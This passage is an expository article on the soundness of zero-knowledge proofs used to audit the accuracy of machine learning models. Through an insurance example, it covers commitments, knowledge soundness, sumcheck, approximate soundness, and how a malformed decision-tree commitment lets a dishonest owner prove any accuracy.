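# Soundness of accuracy claims in zero-knowledge audits of machine learning models

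## What a zero-knowledge accuracy audit is

In a zero-knowledge accuracy audit, the owner of a machine learning model proves to an outsider that the model reaches a stated accuracy, while keeping the model secret. The audit uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985 for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

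Suppose an insurance company uses a model to approve or deny claims. The company says the model is 95% accurate and an auditor wants evidence, but the company refuses to hand the model over because competitors could copy it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and adds that the insurer has a motive to cheat, because it saves money whenever it denies a claim and so may prefer a worse model.

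In one simpler arrangement, the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and inspects the model, but then the insurer has to trust the auditor with its property and the public has to take the auditor's word. In another, the auditor sends test claims to the insurer's server and grades the answers, but nobody outside the company knows what produced them. According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the operator of a hosted language model can swap in a cheaper model, store the model's numbers at lower precision, or return saved answers without anyone noticing, and only contracts currently deter this. A zero-knowledge audit replaces trust in the insurer with a mathematical check, though how much assurance that gives depends on what the check covers.

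### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

"95% accurate" can mean two things. Let $h$ be the model and let the test set $S$ consist of $n$ past claims $x_i$, each with the correct decision $y_i$. The measured accuracy is the share of the test set that the model labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

The true accuracy is the probability that the model is right on a new claim from the population of interest, which statisticians describe by a probability distribution $D$:

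$$\mathrm{acc}_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) = y]$$

Measured accuracy is the share of test claims that the model gets right. If it gets 950 of 1,000 right, its measured accuracy is 95%, and anyone with the model and the list of claims can confirm this. But customers care about the model's true accuracy, which nobody can compute this way because most of the claims it covers do not exist yet.

Measured accuracy is usually close to true accuracy if the auditor draws the test claims at random from $D$, independently of the model. With 1,000 claims and a true accuracy of 95%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1000}$, or about 0.7 percentage points, and will rarely be off by more than two points. The calculation depends on this independence. Luck and colleagues built models with knowledge of the test data, and one scored above 99% on the test set but below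 30% on fresh examples from the same distribution.

An accuracy of 95%, even if true, doesn't show whether the model's errors are wrongful approvals or wrongful denials. If half of all claims are valid and every error is a wrongful denial, the model denies one valid claim in ten.

### Commitments

Before proving anything about the model, the insurer has to pin down which model it means. It does so with a commitment, a short string that fixes a secret value without revealing it:

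$$\mathrm{com} = \mathrm{Commit}(h; \rho)$$

Here $\rho$ is a random string that the insurer also keeps secret. One simple construction hashes $h$ and $\rho$ together with a cryptographic hash function. To open the commitment, the insurer would publish $h$ and $\rho$, and anyone could recompute the hash and compare it with the commitment.

A commitment needs two properties. Hiding means that the string gives away nothing about the model. In the formal version, an adversary $A$ names any two models, receives a commitment to one of them, chosen by a secret coin flip $b$, and tries to guess which:

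$$\left|\Pr[A(\mathrm{com}) = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

The quantity $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the security parameter $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the scheme. Hiding lets the insurer publish the string without revealing its model. Without the randomness $\rho$, a competitor who suspected that the insurer had licensed a particular off-the-shelf model could hash that model and look for a match.

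Binding protects the other side. No efficient algorithm can find two different models that open the same string:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho) = \mathrm{Commit}(h';\rho') \text{ and } h \neq h'] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

So the insurer cannot present an accurate model to the auditor and later claim that the string stood for a cheaper one. The qualifier "efficient" is necessary because there are far more multi-gigabyte models than 32-byte strings, so many models must share each string. Binding depends on how hard it is to find two models that share one.

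### Proofs

Cryptographers call the insurer the prover and the auditor the verifier. The public claim is the statement, here $x = (\mathrm{com}, S, 0.95)$. The secret data that makes it true is the witness, $w = (h, \rho)$. A relation $R$ spells out what "makes it true" means:

$$(x, w) \in R \iff \mathrm{com} = \mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho) \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{acc}_S(h) \ge 0.95$$

Write $\langle P(w), V\rangle(x) = 1$ when the verifier $V$ accepts after talking to the prover $P$. Completeness protects an honest insurer. If its committed model really scores 95% on $S$ and both sides follow the rules, the auditor always accepts:

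$$(x,w) \in R \implies \Pr[\langle P(w), V\rangle(x) = 1] = 1$$

Soundness protects the auditor. If the statement is false, meaning that no witness for it exists, then any efficient prover $P^*$, however it departs from the rules, succeeds only with a very small probability $\varepsilon$, the soundness error:

$$\Pr[\langle P^*, V\rangle(x) = 1] \le \varepsilon$$

Solberg (2026) calculates a soundness error of $2^{-103}$, or about one in $10^{31}$, for *Sable*, a proof system for language models.

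Some soundness error is unavoidable because the verifier checks billions of hidden multiplications by testing randomly chosen points. The prover rewrites the model's computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime, commits to the intermediate values, and treats the list of values as a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a single wrong value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, and the verifier will notice it at nearly any random point. The soundness error includes the chance that the verifier picks one of the few points where the false polynomial and the correct one agree.

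Plain soundness rules out only statements for which no witness exists. This leaves a gap in audits, because with some commitments a witness nearly always exists. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses Pedersen commitments to audit language models. These commitments hide their contents perfectly, so for every string and every possible content there is some $\rho$ that fits. If any model scores 95% on the test set, the statement "some model inside this string scores 95%" is therefore true, whatever the insurer actually has on its computers.

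Knowledge soundness closes the gap by requiring that the prover know a witness. Cryptographers make "know" precise with an extractor, an efficient algorithm that gets access to the prover's program, can run it repeatedly with different random challenges, and has to write out a witness. Let $p_{\mathrm{acc}}$ be the probability that the verifier accepts the prover and $p_{\mathrm{ext}}$ the probability that the extractor succeeds. The requirement is

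$$p_{\mathrm{ext}} \ge p_{\mathrm{acc}} - \kappa$$

for a tiny $\kappa$, the knowledge error. No one runs the extractor during an audit. It is a device for the security proof: if an algorithm can read a model with 95% measured accuracy out of the insurer's own program, the insurer had such a model. Binding then does the rest, since the insurer cannot come up with a second model for the same string.

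The last property, zero knowledge, protects the insurer's secret. There must be an efficient simulator $\mathrm{Sim}$ that sees only the public statement and produces a fake record of the conversation which no efficient algorithm $A$ can tell from the real one:

$$\left|\Pr[A(\mathrm{view}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\mathrm{Sim}(x)) = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

If the auditor could have produced the whole record alone, the auditor learns nothing about the model from it except that the statement is true. Everything in the statement is still public, including the test set, the accuracy figure and often the architecture. In the setting of Liang and colleagues, the auditor knows the layout of the network, and the proof hides only the weights (the numbers that training produced) and the intermediate results.

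### The course of an audit

With these tools an audit of the insurer usually has four steps.

1. The insurer commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor fixes a test set of claims with known correct decisions.
3. The insurer runs the committed model on the test set and gives the auditor an accuracy proof, which shows that the model labels at least 95% of the claims correctly. If the proof checks out, the auditor certifies the commitment, for instance by signing it.
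4. When a customer later files a claim, the insurer returns its decision together with a prediction proof, which shows that the certified model gives this decision on this claim.

Audits differ in whether the model's owner commits to the model before or after the test set is fixed, and the order affects how far the accuracy figure can be trusted. In the workflow that Luck and colleagues take as typical, the insurer sees the test set before it commits to its model.

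An insurer could prove accuracy with a separate prediction proof for each test claim and let the auditor count the correct answers. The auditor would then also learn which claims the model got wrong. Dedicated accuracy proofs check and count the predictions inside the proof, so the auditor learns only the total, or only that it clears the threshold. They can also share work between test claims.

An interactive proof convinces only the auditor who chose the random challenges, so customers depend on that auditor's signature. A non-interactive proof is a single file that anyone can check later. Liang and colleagues use non-interactive proofs so that users of a model can verify its certificate themselves, without the computing power needed to produce it.

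Customers, business partners and regulators might rely on such a certificate. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A cryptographic proof could support that declaration, though the Act does not require one. The duty is not yet in force. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

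### From decision trees to language models

Accuracy proofs of this kind go back to 2020, when Jiaheng Zhang, Zhiyong Fang, Yupeng Zhang and Dawn Song published a method for decision trees, models that sort each case through a series of yes-or-no tests. According to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021), the team estimated that a company using existing general-purpose proof systems would need days or months to prove the accuracy of a common model. The new method took less than 300 seconds for a decision tree.

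Proofs for convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, followed a year later. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) proved a single prediction of VGG16, a network with 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds, and the proof took only 59.3 milliseconds to verify. It also proved the network's accuracy on 20 images. This was a very small test, because on 20 random examples, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a standard deviation of almost five percentage points. Proving 1,000 predictions one after another at the same speed would have taken about a day.

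An insurer today would more likely use gradient boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and do well on tables of customer data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system that covers both the training of such models and their predictions. Its intended uses include risk assessment.

Language models are far larger, but proving times for them have fallen quickly. According to Solberg, a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor in 2025. Proving times depend heavily on the hardware and on how much of the computation a system covers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve, an open-source prover, on 32 processor threads with inputs of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). Proving took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model in the comparison and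 526 seconds for the largest.

Graphics processors have since made proofs practical for much larger models. Liang and colleagues, whose system proves a model's score on data that the auditor picks, report 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, at 512 tokens. These totals add up separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on synthetic inputs, so they only indicate how long a full audit would take. In *Sable*, Solberg timed complete proofs, which took 92.5 seconds for all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 4,096 tokens and a single graphics processor. But these proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model entirely, and an insurer that decides claims every day could produce that many.

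FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with *Sable*, does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one graphics processor, it proves windows of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second, or roughly nine seconds per window. By default each proof covers one output token, which would be enough for a verdict of "approve" or "deny". At that rate, proving the verdicts on 1,000 short claim files would take about two and a half hours.

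*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a survey, still classed such systems as early-stage infrastructure, unfit to replace ordinary high-volume serving of language models. This is still a fair description for chatbots, since a *Sable* proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Slow proofs are less of a problem for an accuracy audit, which happens once per model and can run overnight. Each insurance claim needs its own prediction proof, but the customer can usually wait a few minutes for a decision.

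Language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary between machines, but proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Solberg therefore first converts the model to an integer version, which does not perfectly reproduce the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions rank the same next token highest at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. On two standard benchmarks, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An accuracy proof for such a system is about the integer version, so the accuracy figure applies to customers only if the insurer serves them that version too.

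An accepted proof thus establishes a definite fact about a commitment, a list of test claims and a number. The insurer advertises something broader, that its model is 95% accurate, so we need to specify exactly which statement it has proved.

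## Soundness for a single prediction

The narrowest claim in an audit concerns a single prediction. If a customer files an insurance claim and the insurer replies "deny", a prediction proof should show that the certified model gives this answer. According to Luck and colleagues, the proof must show both that a private model computed the answer from the customer's input and that this model matches the commitment the auditor approved. Without the second requirement, the insurer could use any model.

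### The prediction game

Cryptographers define soundness as a game that a cheating prover tries to win. The adversary $A$, which stands for any efficient program the insurer might run, produces a commitment, an input $x$, an answer $y$ and a proof $\pi$. It wins if the verifier accepts although the committed model's answer on $x$ is not $y$. A proof system is sound for predictions if every such $A$ wins with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

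$$\Pr\left[\begin{array}{l} V(\mathrm{pp},\mathrm{com},x,y,\pi)=1 \\ \text{and } h(x)\neq y \end{array} \;:\; \begin{array}{l} \mathrm{pp}\leftarrow \mathrm{Setup}(1^\lambda) \\ (h,\rho,x,y,\pi)\leftarrow A(\mathrm{pp}) \\ \mathrm{com}=\mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho)\end{array}\right]\le \varepsilon$$

The game is to the right of the colon, and the adversary's winning condition is to the left. $\mathrm{Setup}$ generates the public parameters $\mathrm{pp}$ that both sides use, at security level $\lambda$. The adversary then picks $x$, $y$, $\pi$, and the model $h$ and randomness $\rho$ that determine the commitment. $V(\ldots)=1$ means that the verifier accepts, and $h(x)$ is the answer the committed model gives when run honestly. The soundness error $\varepsilon$ should be negligible in $\lambda$.

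In a real audit, the insurer never reveals $h$ and $\rho$. In the game, the adversary names them only so that "the committed model" has a definite meaning, since some commitments are consistent with every possible model.

The adversary chooses $x$, so the guarantee covers every claim a customer might file. It also chooses $h$, so the guarantee holds for bad models as well as good ones. For example, if the certified model denies every claim, the insurer can truthfully prove each denial. $h$ must be a function that gives one answer per input. A language model meets this condition only if it always picks the most probable word or if the statement also fixes the random numbers used to pick words.

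Wang defines integrity for NanoZK by the same condition. The definition doesn't have to list particular tricks, because any trick that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer counts as a win for the attacker.

### From a wrong answer to a failed check

A toy model scores a claim with two features $a$ and $b$ as $s = 2a + 3b$ and approves it if $s$ is at least 20. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 97. The computation has three steps, each with its own equation: $u = 2a$, $v = 3b$ and $s = u + v$. For a claim with $a = 4$ and $b = 5$, the correct values are $u = 8$, $v = 15$ and $s = 23$, so the model approves the claim.

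Suppose the insurer wants to deny the claim and reports $s = 19$. If it keeps $u$ and $v$ unchanged, the third equation is off by $-4$. Changing $v$ to $11$ fixes the third equation but breaks the second. No choice of $u$ and $v$ satisfies all the equations with $s = 19$, because the equations have only one solution once the input and the weights are fixed.

A real model has far too many equations to check one by one, so the verifier checks a random combination of them. Let $e_1, e_2, e_3$ be the amounts by which the three equations are off. The verifier picks a random $r$ and the prover has to show that

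$$e_1 + e_2\,r + e_3\,r^2 = 0 \pmod{97}$$

If any error is nonzero, the left side is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most two. It has at most two roots among the 97 possible values of $r$, so the false answer goes undetected with probability at most 2/97. Real systems use much larger primes. Wang estimates that a single proof for the smallest GPT-2 model would need more than a billion equations, and works modulo a prime of about $2^{255}$. With a billion equations, the same argument gives a failure probability of around $2 \times 10^{-68}$.

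The prover must commit to its values before it learns $r$. If the insurer knew in advance that $r$ would be 2, it could write $v = 7$ and $s = 19$. The second equation would be off by $-8$ and the third by 4, and the combination $-8 \times 2 + 4 \times 4$ would be zero. In an interactive proof, the verifier enforces the order by sending $r$ only after the prover has committed, while in a non-interactive proof the prover computes $r$ by hashing what it has already sent.

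zkCNN, the proof system for image classifiers by Liu and colleagues, finds errors with the sumcheck protocol. Most of the work in a neural network consists of long sums of products, and sumcheck lets a verifier test such a sum without adding it up. The prover claims that

$$H = \sum_{b_1,\ldots,b_k \in \{0,1\}} g(b_1,\ldots,b_k)$$

where $g$ is a polynomial that encodes the terms. In the first round, the prover leaves $b_1$ open as a variable $t$, sums over all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial $g_1(t)$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = H$, picks a random $r_1$, and asks the prover to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$, which is a sum with one variable fewer. After $k$ rounds no sum remains, only the value of $g$ at one random point.

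If $H$ is false, the correct $g_1$ would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the claimed value of $g_1(r_1)$ is also false, except with probability at most $d/p$, where $p$ is the prime. The same argument applies in each later round, so the prover passes all $k$ rounds with probability at most $kd/p$. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so with $d = 2$ and the prime above, this bound is about $10^{-75}$.

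zkCNN applies this layer by layer, following a method by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The protocol starts with the claimed output and reduces it to a claim about the layer before, then to a claim about the layer before that, until it reaches the input and the weights. For convolutions, the main operation in image classifiers, Liu and colleagues designed a special sumcheck in which the prover's extra work grows more slowly than the work of computing the convolution. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, have since cut the proving time for VGG16 from 88.3 to 12.6 seconds.

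The verifier knows the input, so it can check the claim about the input directly. It doesn't know the weights, so for the last claim it relies on the prover to open the committed weight polynomial at a single random point. The proof's soundness therefore depends on what the commitment scheme guarantees about that opening.

### Plain soundness and knowledge soundness

A prediction proof proves that some pair $(h,\rho)$ satisfies both $\mathrm{com} = \mathrm{Commit}(h;\rho)$ and $h(x) = y$. If the commitment is perfectly hiding, the same $\mathrm{com}$ is a valid commitment to a model that approves the claim and to another that denies it, so plain soundness rules out neither answer.

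A prediction proof therefore needs knowledge soundness, which requires an extractor. A small example shows how an extractor can succeed even though the proof reveals nothing. Suppose the secret is one weight $w$, again modulo 97. The prover picks a random mask $m$ and commits to it, the verifier sends a challenge $c$, and the prover answers with $z = m + cw$. The verifier checks $z$ against the commitments to $m$ and $w$.

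One answer gives the verifier one equation with two unknowns, the weight $w$ and the mask. For every possible $w$ some mask fits, so the verifier learns nothing about $w$. The extractor, unlike the verifier, can rewind the prover's program. It runs the program until the mask is fixed, saves the state, sends $c = 3$ and receives, say, 41. Then it restores the state, sends $c = 5$ and receives 55. The mask is the same both times, so the difference of 14 must be twice the weight, and $w = 7$. With more weights, the extractor needs more answers to solve for them.

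This procedure doesn't guess the weight or break the commitment, so the program must have contained the weight in some form. A prover without a model might answer one challenge by luck, but it couldn't answer many different challenges consistently.

Knowledge soundness and binding together imply soundness in the prediction game. Suppose an adversary wins with a model $h$ that approves the claim while the proof says "deny". Except with probability $\kappa$, the knowledge error, the extractor finds a pair $(h',\rho')$ for the same commitment with $h'(x)$ = "deny". The two models answer differently, so they can't be the same model, and the adversary and the extractor together have opened one string in two ways. If that happens with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bind}}$, then

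$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \kappa + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{bind}}$$

Fiore (2024), in slides for a talk in Edinburgh, likewise attributes the integrity of a prediction to the soundness of the proof and the binding property of the commitment.

The commitment scheme determines which notion of soundness zkCNN satisfies. The sumcheck part only tests claims about a weight polynomial and doesn't produce one. zkCNN is knowledge sound if an extractor can recover the whole polynomial, which is the witness, from any prover able to open it at random points. Otherwise, the argument covers only provers that formed their commitment properly. The prediction game has the same limitation because the adversary must name a valid model, so a string that contains no valid model needs separate treatment.

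### Where 3 × 10⁻³⁷ comes from

Wang gives NanoZK's soundness error as $3 \times 10^{-37}$. Most of this is an allowance for someone breaking the cryptography, so it is far larger than the chance that a false proof passes the check at a random point by luck.

NanoZK splits a language model into parts and proves each one separately. A model with $L$ transformer blocks (the repeated units that do most of the computation) has $L + 2$ parts, because the first step, which turns words into numbers, and the last, which turns numbers into words, have their own proofs. The prover publishes a commitment to the hidden values that each part passes to the next. Each proof shows that the part's output follows from its input and from weights that belong to the committed model.

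For the security argument, an extractor pulls the hidden values out of every proof. Neighbouring proofs refer to the same commitment, so the values that leave one part must equal the values that enter the next. If everything fits together, the extracted values form one honest run of the model and the answer is right. So a wrong answer requires at least one of these failures somewhere:

- the extractor fails on an accepted proof, for example because the part's output doesn't follow from its input;
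- the prover opens a commitment between two parts in two different ways;
- the prover finds a collision in SHA-256, the hash function that links the commitments into a chain.

Wang assumes that each failure has a probability of at most $2^{-128}$ per part, and adds them up. For a model with 32 blocks this gives

$$\varepsilon \le 3 \times (32 + 2) \times 2^{-128} = 102 \times 2^{-128} \approx 3 \times 10^{-37}$$

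With 12 blocks, as in the smallest GPT-2, the bound is $1.2 \times 10^{-37}$. Wang's appendix mistakenly gives $3 \times 10^{-37}$ here too.

The addition is rigorous, but the $2^{-128}$ is an assumption that depends on how much computing the attacker can do. Someone who computes $2^{64}$ SHA-256 hashes finds a collision with a probability of about $2^{-129}$, in line with Wang's figure. With $2^{80}$ hashes, the probability rises to about $2^{-97}$, which is still tiny. The bound would not hold against an attacker with a large quantum computer, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem that NanoZK's commitments depend on. The bound also assumes that the equations describe the model correctly, and mistakes in programming them are much more likely than any of these events.

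It also applies only if the auditor checks every part. Wang also considers audits that save work by checking only some of them. If the auditor picks 17 of the 34 parts at random, it misses a single falsified part half the time. An insurer that cheats in ten such audits has about a one in a thousand chance of escaping detection every time. The auditor has to choose the parts after the insurer has committed to all the hidden values. Otherwise, the insurer can cheat in a part that won't be checked.

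### Approximate answers and substitute models

NanoZK replaces functions such as the exponential with tables and interpolation, so its guarantee applies to a slightly altered model $h$. The proof is still exact for that model, so an answer that is wrong only in the last digit counts as false. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the claim itself to gain speed.

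In the protocol, the prover runs the model and commits to the trace, a list of every artificial neuron's value. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the prover reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes that step. On Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds. zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024, took 388 seconds on the same machine.

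The protocol is not zero-knowledge. It reveals some of the weights each time, so in its present form it would not suit an insurer that wants to keep its model secret. Anchuri and colleagues also assume that someone has computed the commitment to the model correctly. Their definitions still matter for audits because they describe what a verifier gets from spot checks.

The strongest of these definitions is full soundness. Let $\Delta$ measure the distance between two outputs, for instance between two lists of probabilities, and let $\tilde y$ be the answer that the prover reports. A protocol has full $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-soundness if, for every efficient adversary,

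$$\Pr\big[\Delta(h(x),\tilde y) > \delta \ \text{ and the verifier accepts } \tilde y\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here the adversary knows $h$ and $x$ and may report any answer with any trace. The formula resembles the one for the prediction game, but errors up to $\delta$ no longer count, and $\varepsilon$ may be a few percent. The model and query come from fixed probability distributions, whereas in the prediction game the adversary picks both.

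Other-model soundness restricts the prover much further. The prover must report $\tilde y = \tilde h(x)$ for a substitute model $\tilde h$, drawn from its own distribution, and must commit to the honest trace of $\tilde h$. This describes a lazy provider that runs a cheaper model but otherwise follows the protocol. Strong other-model soundness is an intermediate notion in which the answer still comes from $\tilde h$ but the prover may forge the trace. Full soundness implies strong other-model soundness, which implies other-model soundness.

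Anchuri and colleagues derive other-model soundness from two assumptions. The first, trace separation, is that models whose outputs differ clearly also have clearly different traces, except with probability $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{sep}}$. The second is that the path test misses a clearly different trace with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tst}}$. A substitute model gets through only if one of these fails, so

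$$\varepsilon \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{tst}}$$

Checking more paths reduces $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tst}}$, but it doesn't help with queries on which the two traces are nearly identical. The bound also assumes that the model is drawn from a distribution, so it doesn't cover an owner who designs the certified model and its substitute together so that their traces match. In an audit, the owner has the opportunity and the motive to do this.

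The bound on $\varepsilon$ is also easy to misread, because it limits the joint probability that the answer is wrong and the verifier accepts. If a model that uses less compute differs from the certified one on only 1% of queries, $\varepsilon$ is at most 1% even when the verifier accepts everything.

Anchuri and colleagues explain how to estimate both terms and give example targets of 1% and 5%, which would make the soundness error about 6%. They don't estimate the actual error. In their experiments, they measure how far activations (the neurons' values) are from the honest ones, where zero is a perfect match. For two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and one on dogs and squirrels, the smallest average distance along any of 176,100 random paths was 0.070. For the chat version of Llama-2-7B and its base model, the median was about 0.105.

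No path in the first experiment had a distance close to zero. This would put the rate of misses below 0.002% with 95% confidence if the paths were independent trials, but they all compare the same two classifiers. The definition covers a whole distribution of substitutes, and the experiment sampled only one. The distance also compares activations with the honest ones, which the verifier never sees. The verifier only checks whether each revealed value follows from the values before it, so a large distance alone doesn't guarantee that the test will catch a wrong computation. For example, if the insurer ran the certified model on another customer's claim, nearly all the activations would be wrong, but only the checks next to the input would fail. The test would probably still catch this, because every path contains one of those checks.

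The experiments with forged traces come closest to measuring an error rate. On a small three-layer network, Anchuri and colleagues worked backwards from the output to reconstruct plausible activations. Of 120 attempts, none came within 0.001 of the true values in all layers at once, about 12% came within 0.01, and 73% came within 0.1. A verifier has to tolerate some deviation because different computers round differently, and these figures suggest that the tolerance must be very small. On Llama-2-7B, a similar search came no closer than 0.373, but an attempt to swap the most and least probable next words got to 0.031.

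This protocol does not achieve full soundness. If the prover falsifies one neuron in a layer of $N$ and computes everything after it correctly, a random path hits that neuron with probability $1/N$. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the width of Llama-2-7B's hidden layers, one path misses it 99.98% of the time. Reducing the soundness error to 1% would take almost 19,000 paths, and at 3.4 megabytes per path the proof would be about 64 gigabytes.

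### Three ways to cheat on one claim

The notions differ most clearly when applied to particular lies. Exact soundness in this table means soundness in the prediction game.

| What the insurer does | Exact soundness | Full $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-soundness | Other-model soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a cheaper model | Excludes every different answer | Excludes answers more than $\delta$ away | Excludes answers more than $\delta$ away, if the insurer submits the cheap model's real trace |
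| Flips one label | Excludes it | Excludes it if the flip counts as more than $\delta$ | Does not apply |
| Slightly perturbs the output | Excludes it | Allows it up to $\delta$ | Does not apply |

If the insurer swaps in a model that takes less computation and it gives the same answer as the certified one, the insurer's claim about the prediction is still true, and the swap is not cheating under any of the definitions. With an exact proof, the swap would save no computation, because the insurer needs the certified model's intermediate values to build the proof. The path test may detect such a swap even though its definition allows it. In the classifier experiment, both models were given pictures of dogs, which both can recognise, and their activations still differed.

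A weak test is also most useful for models that take little compute to run. An insurer that uses such a model for thousands of claims gives the verifier thousands of chances to detect cheating, and Anchuri and colleagues argue that heavy penalties can deter such a provider even if each check is unlikely to catch it. But if the insurer falsifies the result for only one customer's claim, a weak test will probably miss it.

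That customer's label was flipped. The certified model approves the claim, but the insurer reports a denial without running any other model. Whether approximate soundness rules this out depends on how $\Delta$ measures distance. If it compares final decisions, a flip is the largest possible error. If it compares probabilities, a model that favours approval by 51% to 49% is only two percentage points away from one that favours denial by the same margin. With $\delta$ at five points, the insurer could deny every such borderline claim and still satisfy approximate soundness.

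The $1/N$ limit from Anchuri and colleagues suggests that other-model soundness does not extend to full soundness, even for models with only two possible outputs. They argue that it does for these models, because a cheating prover can only flip the answer. But flipping the answer fixes only the end of the trace, and the prover can still forge the rest. If a false value in one hidden neuron is enough to change the decision, a random path is as unlikely to find it as before.

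Honest providers can produce slightly different floating-point results, so a verifier that required identical results would reject them. A deviation in the fourth decimal place rarely matters for a chatbot, but it matters more when the output is an amount of money. If a model sets insurance payouts and $\delta$ allows an error of 1%, the insurer can underpay every customer by 1% and each answer still counts as correct.

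## Commitments that do not contain a valid model

Binding stops the insurer from changing the contents of a commitment, but it doesn't guarantee that the contents are a valid model. The insurer could commit to random numbers, or to a damaged model that gives two different outputs for the same input, and the commitment would look like any other. The prediction game doesn't cover this case.

In *Lookup Arguments*, Campanelli, Faonio and colleagues (2024) studied the problem for decision trees. In their example, a dishonest owner can use a malformed commitment to prove contradictory predictions.

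### A decision tree as a table of boxes

Suppose the insurer's tree uses two features, the claim amount in hundreds of dollars and the policy's age in months, and both run from 0 to 99. The tree first tests whether the amount is below 50 and approves the claim if it is. Otherwise, it denies the claim if the policy is less than 12 months old and approves it if not.

Each leaf (an endpoint of the tree, where it gives its answer) corresponds to a box, which is a range for every feature:

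| Leaf | Amount | Policy age | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 ≤ amount < 50 | 0 ≤ age < 100 | approve |
| B | 50 ≤ amount < 100 | 0 ≤ age < 12 | deny |
| C | 50 ≤ amount < 100 | 12 ≤ age < 100 | approve |

With $d$ features, a row consists of $2d + 1$ numbers: a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and the label. Campanelli and colleagues commit to this table. To prove a prediction, the prover takes the row whose bounds contain the claim and commits to it separately. It then proves in zero knowledge that this row occurs in the committed table, that every feature of the claim lies within the row's bounds, and that the row has the announced label.

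The prover uses a lookup argument to show that the row occurs in the table. A lookup argument proves that some committed values come from a larger committed table. This makes predictions fast to prove, because the prover doesn't have to retrace the path through the tree. But a prediction proof then doesn't check whether the table came from a tree.

### One leaf with two labels

Suppose the insurer adds a row D to the table, with the same box as B but the label "approve". A claim for $7,000 on a six-month-old policy now fits two rows. The insurer can use B to prove that the model denies the claim and D to prove that the model approves it. Both proofs are valid, since both rows are in the table. Binding doesn't prevent this, since the table never changes.

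The earlier derivation of soundness from knowledge soundness and binding fails when the commitment does not contain a valid model. It relied on the fact that two extracted models with different answers can't be the same model, but here the extractor recovers the same table both times, and that table supports both answers.

Now take a test set of ten claims. Four of them fall into box B, and the tree is right on five of the other six. For each of the four, the insurer can pick the row with the correct label or the row with the wrong one, so it can prove any score from 5 to 9 out of 10. In general, if $m$ of the $n$ test claims fall into leaves with both labels, and the tree labels $c$ of the remaining claims correctly, the provable accuracy figures are

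$$\frac{c}{n},\ \frac{c+1}{n},\ \ldots,\ \frac{c+m}{n}$$

If the insurer lists all three leaves twice, $m = 10$ and $c = 0$, and it can prove any accuracy from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. To prove 100%, it only has to look up the correct decisions, which the auditor supplies with the test set.

The insurer doesn't need to know the test claims when it commits, because it picks the rows later, while making the proof. Drawing fresh test data after the commitment is therefore no defence.

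Once the auditor has certified the table as 100% accurate, the insurer can use the "deny" rows for every customer and issue a valid prediction proof with each denial. Two contradictory proofs for the same claim would expose the fraud, but the insurer has no reason to issue both.

### What makes a table a tree

To fix this, the owner proves once that the rows are the leaves of a real tree. The leaves alone don't show this, so the owner also commits to a box for each internal node (each question in the tree). For example, the box for the tree's second question contains all claims with an amount of at least 50. Further commitments record each internal node's children and the features it splits on.

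Write $a_v$ and $b_v$ for the lists of lower and upper bounds of node $v$'s box. The root's box must cover every possible input. If node $p$ has the left child $l$ and the right child $r$, then the children's boxes must satisfy

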